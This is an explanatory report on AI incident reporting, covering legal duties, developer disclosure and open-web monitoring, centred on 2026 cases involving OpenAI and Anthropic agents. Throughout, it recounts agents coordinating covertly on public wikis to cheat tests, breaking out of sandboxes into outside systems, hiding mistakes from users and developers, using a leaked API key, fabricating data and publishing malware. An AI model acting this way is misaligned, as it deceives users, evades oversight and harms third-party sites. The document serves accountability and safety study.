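# Shared incident reporting for frontier AI from developer disclosures and independent monitoring

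## What counts as an AI incident and who can see it

On 4 September 2026, a small group of outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a nearly dormant German wiki for programmers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the agents used the site as a message board to trade tips on cheating in tests that OpenAI had set them. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks without disclosing it, and the company confirmed it only the day after the researchers published.

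Shared incident reporting would put AI incidents into a single record that several organisations can read and add to, whoever noticed the incident first. Aviation and nuclear power have long recorded their failures this way. AI has some parts of such a system. A few laws require developers to report the worst incidents to an authority, some companies publish accounts of their own failures, public databases collect cases from the news, and since 2026 volunteers have searched the open web for traces that AI agents leave behind. These efforts use different definitions and evidence, and are mostly unconnected.

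A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as browsing the web or running code, over many steps. Developers test many agents on tasks before customers can use them, usually in a closed-off computing environment called a sandbox. An agent can therefore affect someone else's website before the model behind it is released.

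Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from the model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives OpenAI's own definition, which is nearly the same. Misalignment and harm can occur separately. A model that conceals a mistake from its user is misaligned even if the mistake harms nobody, while a fraudster who uses a face-swapping tool to get past a bank's identity check does harm with a system that worked as its makers intended. The choice of term also matters for reporting, because existing laws require companies to report incidents, whereas OpenAI called the wiki affair an instance of misalignment and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

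### Incidents and near misses

Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or went beyond what its operators had authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox without damaging anything is arguably both, and the organisations that keep incident records disagree about how to handle such cases.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. Under the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental,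 labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, uses a looser definition: "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment". A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also includes potential harm but covers only events that become public. Taken literally, its definition would not have counted the DseWiki affair as an incident until it became public on 4 September.

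A case from the same autumn shows how the wording of a definition affects what gets recorded. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) covers an investigation by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, into agents on its own sites. Some had tried and failed to use Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, as a relay for fetching data from other websites. The AI Incident Database could record that as a near harm, but it would not count as an incident under the OECD's definition. OpenAI's agents had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, and the Foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. An OECD-style record of the outage would depend on how firmly someone could establish that link.

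The OECD's public incidents monitor, which draws on news coverage, has a separate label, "AI Hazard", for harm that has not happened. The monitor applied it in the OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) because harm was plausible and nobody had reported any. But that entry concerns a company's warning about future models, not a near miss, so anyone using the hazard label to count near misses would have to separate them from forecasts by hand. The monitor classified the wiki incident as direct harm to property and to a virtual community in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026). The AI-generated summary on that page places the events in spring 2024, two years too early, so the category may be more reliable than the summary.

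Legal definitions, covered in the next section, are mostly narrower. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the EU code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents doesn't fit cleanly into either category.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that fields with a longer history of dangerous failure build near-miss surveillance into their detection systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A record limited to realised harm captures hazards only after they have caused harm. Including near misses would increase the volume of reports, however. A rule that required developers to report every odd output would bury the serious cases, and developers would each interpret a vague rule differently. These concerns are valid, though the companies that would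 have to do the reporting raise them most loudly, and they bear more on how to sort near misses than on whether to collect them.

Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the questions of when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. DseWiki raises both questions. Press accounts of the researchers' findings give more than 15,000 edits or roughly 17,000 posts over about two months, but neither figure is a count of incidents. Within days, volunteers were finding further sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One database editor could reasonably file a single entry for all of this and another a dozen, and their databases would then show different trends.

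### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "incident reporting" to mean any of three activities. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes them. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing is the continuous exchange of findings, threat intelligence and lessons among companies, researchers and governments, before any specific incident. It depends on trust, and participants stop sharing when they fear it will bring a penalty or a lawsuit, or help a rival. Incident reporting is a company's formal notice to a government body that a qualifying event has occurred, given within a set time and usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the event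 and recovering from it in real time, done mostly by the developer's own technical, legal and security staff.

Two of these activities, response and reporting, seem to have taken place in the DseWiki case. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers interpreted as staff discovering the agents and shutting them down. If they were right, this was response. OpenAI also sent an incident report to the European Commission, which confirmed receiving it but would not say when. Neither step informed the public or the owners of other sites the agents might have visited. The Forum's scheme has no separate category for public disclosure, and the public learned of the case outside the scheme, from people who had no duty to report it and who used evidence that OpenAI did not control.

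The brief recommends sharing near misses and other precursor events mainly through voluntary channels, and keeping formal reports for events above a defined threshold. It also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report, since companies would then share less. Both positions are reasonable in principle, but in practice the Frontier Model Forum's own scheme, based on an agreement its members signed in March 2025, has so far run only as a pilot among those six companies. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Near misses shared through it would reach OpenAI's competitors but not the operator of a German wiki. They would not automatically reach a regulator either. The Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it has no part in mandatory reporting, though it says it is exploring sharing with governments.

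### Who holds which evidence

Sidhu and colleagues observe that signals of an AI incident are scattered across developers, cloud providers and the businesses that build on a model, so no single actor can see them all. The table lists six holders of evidence and the reasons each has to share or withhold it.

| Who | Evidence held | Blind spot | Reason to speak | Reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
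| Developer | Full transcripts, including the model's written reasoning; which model ran and with what permissions; the total number of runs | Damage on other people's systems; anything its own monitors miss | Legal duty; influence over future rules; the chance that someone else publishes first | Lawsuits, regulators, rivals, embarrassment |
| Cloud or platform operator | Which customer rented a machine, and how much traffic it sent where | What the agent was trying to do; activity on other providers | Abuse complaints; the health of its own network | Customer confidentiality and revenue |
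| Victim | Server logs, unwanted edits, the bill for repairs | Whose agent it was, why it came, where else it went | To make it stop; to warn others | Cost of investigating; exposure of its own weak security |
| User | One session from start to finish | Whether it happens to anyone else, and why | Complaint, warning, curiosity | Privacy; the user's own misuse; no obvious place to send it |
| Outside researcher | Public traces across many sites; sometimes transcripts, by invitation | Without an invitation, the model's reasoning; with one, everything beyond the agreed scope | Publication is the job | Fear of losing access |
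| Government tester | The model's behaviour in the tester's own trials | Most of what happens in the developer's internal runs and after release | Public mandate | Confidentiality terms; access that may rest on goodwill |

Developers can see far more of an incident than anyone else. A transcript, the written record of an agent's session, can show what instruction the agent received and what reasons it wrote down before it acted. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, saw such transcripts after a separate incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through their own message board, and OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Outsiders could not have reconstructed these transcripts from server logs.

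A developer can hold transcripts without having read them. The DseWiki agents were at work from late May, and OpenAI reportedly learned of them only weeks before September. Part of the reason is scale, and part is that automated monitors cannot catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the cases. Those were ordinary production faults, so the figure is weak evidence of how often monitors miss a misbehaving agent, but it does show that a company's own alarms can leave people to notice a large share of problems.

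Of the sources in the table, only developers can supply the number of runs or uses in which incidents were counted, which is needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI rightly warned that its first six misalignment reports should not be used as evidence of how common such behaviour is. The same caution applies to incidents found by outsiders. Fifteen thousand edits, for example, could come from a tiny fraction of OpenAI's agents or from many of them.

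A cloud operator knows a great deal about who pays for an agent, even though it knows little about the agent's purpose. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* relayed Reuters' finding that public server logs linked much of the DseWiki activity to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Anyone could trace the activity that far, but apart from the customer itself, Microsoft was best placed to identify the account behind it.

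Victims have the clearest motive to report an incident but are the least able to find out what caused it. Wikimedia looked for agents only once it had reason to wonder whether its sites had been affected as others had. It found millions of automated requests, and later complained about how much effort it took to investigate them and establish whose model was responsible. Wikimedia has engineers to do that work, whereas DseWiki was a nearly inactive site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A DseWiki moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, but the public did not learn of the incident until September.

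Some harms never appear in anyone's logs. Sidhu and colleagues note that when the effects are diffuse, the developer may be unable to detect them, and the only evidence is what affected people choose to report. A user's account is necessary but weak evidence, because one session cannot show whether the fault lies in the model, the product around it or the request.

What outside researchers can see depends on whether the company gives them access. The four who worked on the DseWiki report, with the nonprofit Nightingale Collective, did not ask permission and rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reported that they could see only what the agents had posted, and they said themselves that the models' reasoning would reveal far more about motive. OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators see the reasoning, but on its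 own terms. They had a few days on site and a scope of roughly one week, which left out a related compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Redwood called the exercise an excellent precedent. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups need to stay in the company's good graces to keep their access. Both can be right, since the access was unusually deep and OpenAI could have refused it.

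Official status does not guarantee access to evidence either. On 2 September, two days before the DseWiki report, Rep. Casar's office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter complaining that the company had answered an earlier inquiry without releasing the requested logs. A government institute that evaluates models has more direct access to them than Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, did. But it mostly sees how models behave in its own tests, and the DseWiki agents misbehaved during OpenAI's tests.

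### Where incident collection began

The oldest AI incident collection still in use began in late 2018, when the engineer Sean McGregor started work on what became the AI Incident Database. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he modeled it on aviation and nuclear power, industries that systematically record what goes wrong, while AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, helped at first, and a dedicated nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took over. McGregor planned for the database to be part of a federation in which companies and governments would also collect and share incidents.

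In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a paper with 59 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, endorsed that idea. It recommended that developers share more information about incidents, including through common channels. Its definition of an incident already covered near misses, because it included behaviour that "causes or could cause harm". The database was then a pilot, and volunteers and contractors gathered its cases by hand from public sources.

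Brundage and colleagues argued that companies that publish their failures get all the bad publicity while everyone else benefits from the lessons, so by default companies publish their successes and leave the public with a flattering picture. To change this, the paper proposed a neutral third party that would collect private reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the company's name, a secure platform to hold the reports, and researchers to look for patterns in them. Brundage and colleagues also saw a limit that still applies. Regular sharing can show that a company finds and admits some of its incidents, but some further mechanism would be needed to show that it has shared all of them. The people searching wikis in 2026 were, in effect, a crude version of that mechanism.

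McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the federation had "not materialized in the way we hoped", and mainly blamed the fear that a written record of harm would become evidence in court. The database did grow, and the OECD based its common reporting framework partly on work the database had contributed to. Three of the 2020 paper's five lead authors had worked at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own disclosure scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026, twelve days after the Nightingale report.

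## What developers report, by law and by choice

Before outsiders could read about the six events that OpenAI described on 16 September, a monitor or an employee had to notice something odd, somebody had to pass it on, a team had to classify it, and the company had to choose to publish. Laws also require developers to report some events to an authority, usually in confidence. An event can go unreported at any of these steps, and outsiders can rarely tell when that has happened.

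### Noticing an event and naming it

Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers monitor deployed models in layers. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs, and slower, more compute-intensive classifiers recheck whatever the fast ones flag. Other monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that the real-time checks cannot catch. People still have to review the alerts, and more sensitive monitors produce more false alarms. The logs may also lack information that investigators need, because companies can't always record every user input and storing user data raises privacy problems.

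Much of the trouble in 2026 started before deployment, in training runs and tests, where the developer controls the whole environment and ought to see more than it does after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks misalignment flags from step to step during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, and uses them to decide what to investigate and whether to continue a run. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that fixed tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them as tests.

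Real use also turns up failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model trained to work for long stretches. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company then wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole runs. Monitoring whole runs is particularly important for agents, because a run can be unacceptable as a whole even if each action looks acceptable on its own.

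How closely OpenAI watches an agent depends on where the agent runs. According to AI News, an AI monitor checks the company's own coding agents and caught every case that employees had reported, as well as others they hadn't. This is a good sign, though the comparison can't include cases that both the employees and the monitor missed. For customers who build agents on OpenAI's models, coverage depends on the type of request and how it preserves the conversation, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. The monitor for these agents can stop a conversation, but OpenAI warns that it can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that a flag doesn't prove that the agent disobeyed anyone. The number of flags therefore can't be treated as the number of incidents.

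Companies also learn of events from their employees. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy gives staff several ways to raise safety issues and forbids retaliation against them. California law gives some protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported that the three rejected this account and feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, counted the episode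 among the signs of a cultural problem at the company. A system that depends on employees reporting problems works only if they expect no penalty for it, so the public dispute probably makes some OpenAI employees less likely to report, whichever account is right.

How a company classifies an event determines who handles it. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in with a standard security playbook but treated the wiki activity as a research finding, The Next Web reported. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI later defended its silence about the wiki by saying that the activity was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

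Labelling an event a security incident doesn't guarantee that the company has understood it either. Before the Hugging Face intrusion became public, OpenAI's agents had been using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as a message board. By 4 July their activity had caused an outage there, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to wipe the message board. This was a competent server repair, but it deleted some of the evidence that the agents had found a way to coordinate, and OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

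Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), who apply criminology to the year's incidents in *Deviant Machines*, object to the word "misalignment" for a related reason. They argue that it is the developer's word and confines the analysis to the developer, so nobody sees what package registries, platforms and victims also got wrong. They prefer to ask whose rule the agent broke: the user's, the developer's, or that of a third party whose system it touched. A developer's judgement that a departure was acceptable shows the developer's attitude, but not whether the affected website would agree. Under every arrangement described below, the developer makes that judgement first.

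### What the law requires

The main legal duties to report AI incidents come from two provisions of the EU's AI Act and two American state laws. The table lists their terms and their status in December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the safety chapter of the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; for Code signatories, 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 (cybersecurity breach), 10 (death) or 15 (other serious harm) | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
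| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring | A serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Due in August 2026; the Commission proposed postponing the underlying high-risk rules |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
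| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The article requires incident reports "without undue delay" but sets no limit in days. The limits of 2 and 15 days that Fortune (2026) attributed to it come from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. For signatories, the limits run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

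Signatories can begin with a short report, but they must update it at least every four weeks while the incident remains open and send a final version within 60 days of resolving it. The final version must include a root-cause analysis and any related patterns from their monitoring, which can cover near misses. The Code also commits them to look beyond their own logs for incidents, in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to help users and other outsiders report incidents to them.

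The harm threshold is much stricter. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Act defines a serious incident as one that has already led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count, and can appear in a report only as background to an incident that met the threshold.

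The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it still covers testing in real-world conditions. Many of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 ran on unreleased models, in tests that the developer meant to keep closed. When such an agent reaches a live website, a lawyer could argue that this is a laboratory accident or that it is a real-world test, and the answer decides whether the duty applies.

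Reports under Article 55 stay with the authorities, who must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in them. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The agents on the German wiki had already started posting in late May. For most of that summer, a developer that reported late ran little financial risk under Article 55.

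Article 73 defines harm similarly but applies to companies that sell systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as CV-screening tools. A frontier developer would fall under it only by selling such a system itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 would have little to apply to until those rules took effect.

California's SB 53 sets a higher bar than the EU does for most harms, but it reaches one kind of event that European law misses. Sidhu and colleagues give its four categories of critical safety incident:

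- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Incidents in this last category are reportable even if nobody was hurt, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. It must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which a model hiding a mistake in a spreadsheet would not. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks such as a cyberattack conducted without meaningful human oversight that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage in one incident.

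A California report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents through the same office, though few would have the evidence to show that an event meets the definition. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year, so the public might learn how many critical incidents there were but not which developers were involved.

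Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version uses California's definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. A developer that operates in both states will therefore apply the same definition in each but have different reporting deadlines.

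Fortune found no federal law that required OpenAI to disclose the wiki activity, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills to regulate frontier developers. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in 2024, would have set up a voluntary database of AI security incidents, including near misses, but Congress did not pass it.

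### OpenAI's framework of 16 September

Most of what AI agents did wrong in 2026 was more serious than an ordinary bug but less serious than a catastrophe as California defines it, and developers choose whether to publish it. OpenAI admitted that it had published such incidents irregularly. It had often waited to combine several findings in one report or had added them to a new model's system card, the safety document released with it, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reported. The framework commits the company to a regular process.

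It covers far more than any of the laws. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, it applies at every stage from development to deployment and includes agents that act without permission, try to escape oversight or coordinate with one another without approval. An event can count even if it caused no harm and fits no wider pattern. Read literally, this includes nearly everything that Article 55 and SB 53 leave out.

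Any employee can flag a suspected case. Investigators from the safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether the event affected anyone outside the company, and whether to disclose it. Gulf News describes the three tracks into which they sort cases:

| Track | What goes there | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Cases that need little further investigation | 6 business days |
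| Minor investigation | Cases that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, including those that may call for notifying third parties or a broader safety review | None |

OpenAI's published reports include what happened, any harm done and how the company discovered the behaviour. The company promises to publish even when it hasn't "fully explained or mitigated the behavior", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*. This is a concession, because companies usually prefer to announce a fault together with its repair. A rule that lets them wait for the repair can delay publication indefinitely.

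The weak point is the larger-investigation track, which OpenAI said would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Taking longer is reasonable when an agent has damaged somebody else's system, because publishing too early could expose a security hole that the victim hasn't closed. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* lists security, legal considerations and responsible notification as OpenAI's grounds for a longer schedule. But OpenAI has set firm targets for events that mostly stayed inside the company and none for those that affected outsiders. An outer limit of perhaps 90 days, with a public notice that an investigation exists, would have met most of the security objections.

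OpenAI also makes every decision itself. Any employee can ask for publication, but senior safety and alignment leaders judge whether a case needs investigating, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Outsiders cannot see the list of flagged cases or the reasons for rejecting one, so they cannot check whether OpenAI applies its criteria consistently. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and that it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

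### The first six reports

Two of OpenAI's first six reports concern the summaries that agents write for themselves. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the agent summarizes its work and continues from the summary, which then acts as instructions for what it does next. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, an unreleased model from the Astra family put unrelated instructions into 27 such summaries, including one to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI called this extremely rare and saw no obvious reward in training that would explain it.

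Models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries that were more clearly meant to hide mistakes. Mediafax recounts two examples. One agent couldn't find some historical data, so it proposed to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. Another noticed that several source versions didn't match their labels and instructed its continuation not to mention the mismatch. Hürriyet Daily News adds that the models often followed such instructions.

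While looking up earnings figures for a Californian county, another internal model searched public code repositories for exposed API keys, the passwords that programs use. It found one that worked and used it to get some metadata, but not the figures. It then made up the figures and attributed them to the website the user had specified.

The fourth report is about models uploading files to outside services. An agent had worked out the right answer to a question about lakes, but the user wanted a source, so the agent uploaded its own file to a public hosting service to cite it. In a related example, a model uploaded a photograph from its task to use an image-search service. Neither attempt worked, but both files ended up on the internet.

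The fifth also involved Artifactory. Agents in separate training runs used it to read each other's messages and notes, and improved their own answers with them. This concerned OpenAI partly because training and evaluation assume that each run is independent. Agents that share notes break this assumption and also use more computing power than intended.

The last case, from April 2026, involved agents that were building an Excel workbook together and had been told to use only local files. They could not open each other's files because OpenAI had misconfigured the file system, so they uploaded the workbook to a public site and fetched it from there. OpenAI fixed the configuration and later turned off live internet access during training. Its expanded monitoring now treats such an upload as a P0 (top-priority) case.

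Mediafax dates the Astra summaries to 18 July and their discovery to 9 August. It dates the API-key case to 15 May, with discovery ten days later. The Indian Express places the lake upload in October 2025, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026 as the date OpenAI discovered it, some seven months later. OpenAI published the May discoveries on 16 September, 114 days after making them. The new targets could have shortened that delay to two or three weeks, but they cannot shorten the time monitors take to detect an incident.

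OpenAI warned that the six reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. According to CNA, it also said they were an initial set and did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents the framework covers. Both caveats are fair, but the Sol report does contain a rate. Monitors detected concealment of mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked during Sol's training, and in 0.27% during the training of GPT-6 Astra, a later model. These two figures are more useful than the rest of the batch for learning whether the problem is growing or shrinking. However, they cover only monitored summaries in training, so they can't be applied to customers' sessions, and the fall could reflect better concealment as well as better behaviour. Still, OpenAI evidently can publish rates, and future reports should include them by default.

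### Anthropic's four incidents and other developers' practice

Anthropic's main disclosure of the year concerned four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but they did, and they reached real systems, as Lemieux and Abouzeid recount. In one case a model published a malicious software package, and 15 machines installed it.

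This is partly encouraging as a test of self-reporting. The company described its own models attacking strangers' computers and published a damaging detail, the 15 installations, that helps others judge the harm. It also named patterns in the behaviour, using "biased reasoning" for interpreting the evidence selectively to justify carrying on and "recklessness" for persisting despite likely harm.

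Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish evidence that an agent did something from evidence of why it did it. A developer's report is strong evidence of what the agent did, because the developer holds the records and has no reason to invent an embarrassing event. Its explanation of the agent's behavior deserves more caution. The developer wrote the prompt, configured the network and trained the model, so any explanation also divides blame among its own departments, and outsiders can't test it without the transcripts. For example, if the network was open when the prompt said it was closed, part of the cause lies with whoever set up the exercise, and a label that describes the model's reasoning omits this.

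The other weakness is delay. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had all disclosed incidents months after they happened, a complaint OpenAI also faced. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who coded 18 incidents from the 2026 record, caution that their collection includes only incidents that were disclosed. A company that reports four incidents may therefore look worse than a rival that has had ten and reported none.

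Apart from individual disclosures, the other big developers' commitments come mostly from legal requirements. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on this that covers detection, investigation and external reporting, and Anthropic published a compliance framework for the same law. Google, Meta and xAI are large enough that the requirement applies to them too. These frameworks concern events above California's very high threshold and don't commit a company to telling the public about anything smaller.

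Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's full Code of Practice in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it never agreed to the Code's deadlines, so the Commission would have to argue about what "undue delay" means. OpenAI was right that the industry had no common standard for disclosing misalignment, though thezvi mentioned further misalignment reports from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, which suggests that at least those two have kept publishing.

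### Applying the rules to the German wiki

The wiki incident is a good test of all these rules, because the agents plainly did something nobody had authorised but caused only slight damage. The table applies each rule as though it had been in force when OpenAI found out about the incident.

| Rule | Would it have required a report? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the Code | Probably not, since there was no serious harm or breach | AI Office and national authorities | 15 days, if the damage had counted as serious harm to property |
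| Article 73 | No, since the agents were not a high-risk system | – | – |
| SB 53 | Probably not, unless OpenAI's records show deception that raised catastrophic risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Same answer as SB 53 | New York's new office | 72 hours |
| OpenAI's framework | It would have called for an investigation, and probably publication | The public | 6 or 12 business days, or no deadline |

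Whether European law required a report depends on what counts as "serious". Removing thousands of unwanted pages from a nearly dormant site takes a moderator time, but is hard to call serious harm to property, and OpenAI maintained that no security incident had occurred. The company could also argue that the exclusion for pre-market testing applies.

Yet OpenAI did file an incident report with the Commission. Perhaps its lawyers read the duty more broadly than the company's public statements implied, or thought it wiser to file once the story was about to break. The filing date, which has not been disclosed, would help show which explanation is right. If the 15-day limit applied and OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, as Reuters reported, a report filed around the time the story was published may well have been late.

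California's test is harder to apply. The agents used a site outside OpenAI's systems to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's own tests, which somewhat resembles deceiving a developer to subvert its controls. But meeting the definition would require showing that the agents were deceiving OpenAI, rather than writing notes wherever they could, and that the episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The evidence for this is in the models' reasoning, which the Nightingale researchers could not see. So only OpenAI, which would have had to file the report, could tell whether the definition was met. Even if it had reported the episode, the public would have seen at most an anonymous entry in a state summary the following year.

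Only OpenAI's framework clearly covers what happened, since it includes unapproved coordination and doesn't require harm. It is voluntary, and OpenAI wrote it after the researchers had published. Because an outside website was involved, OpenAI could send the case to the framework's larger-investigation track and keep it there for months without breaching any commitment. According to Gulf News, the framework also doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish every unusual output, so the company could again justify silence by saying the behaviour resembled something it had already described.

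None of the four legal rules would have required OpenAI to notify the people who ran the wiki. Under its framework, OpenAI may consider notifying third parties as part of a larger investigation. The moderator who began deleting pages in June had no right to an explanation from anyone and had only the site's edit history to work from.

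## Traces that agents leave on the public internet

The researchers who exposed the DseWiki incident started with little more than the wiki's public pages and logs, which the moderator also had. From this open-source information, meaning material that anyone can lawfully obtain, they worked out roughly what the agents had been doing, when, and who was running them, without help from OpenAI. To do the same for another site, an outsider has to spot something odd, save the evidence before it disappears, attribute and date it, and publish it without exposing bystanders.

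### Finding an anomaly

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September 2026, together with their data. They came to study German wikis after the attack on Hugging Face in July, when they tried several ways of finding other AI agents on the internet. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes their appendix on the method in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, which kinds of website software an agent with read-only access might still be able to write to. Kimi's list included early wikis. When they asked for well-known examples, the program that DseWiki appears to run on came second among the wikis.

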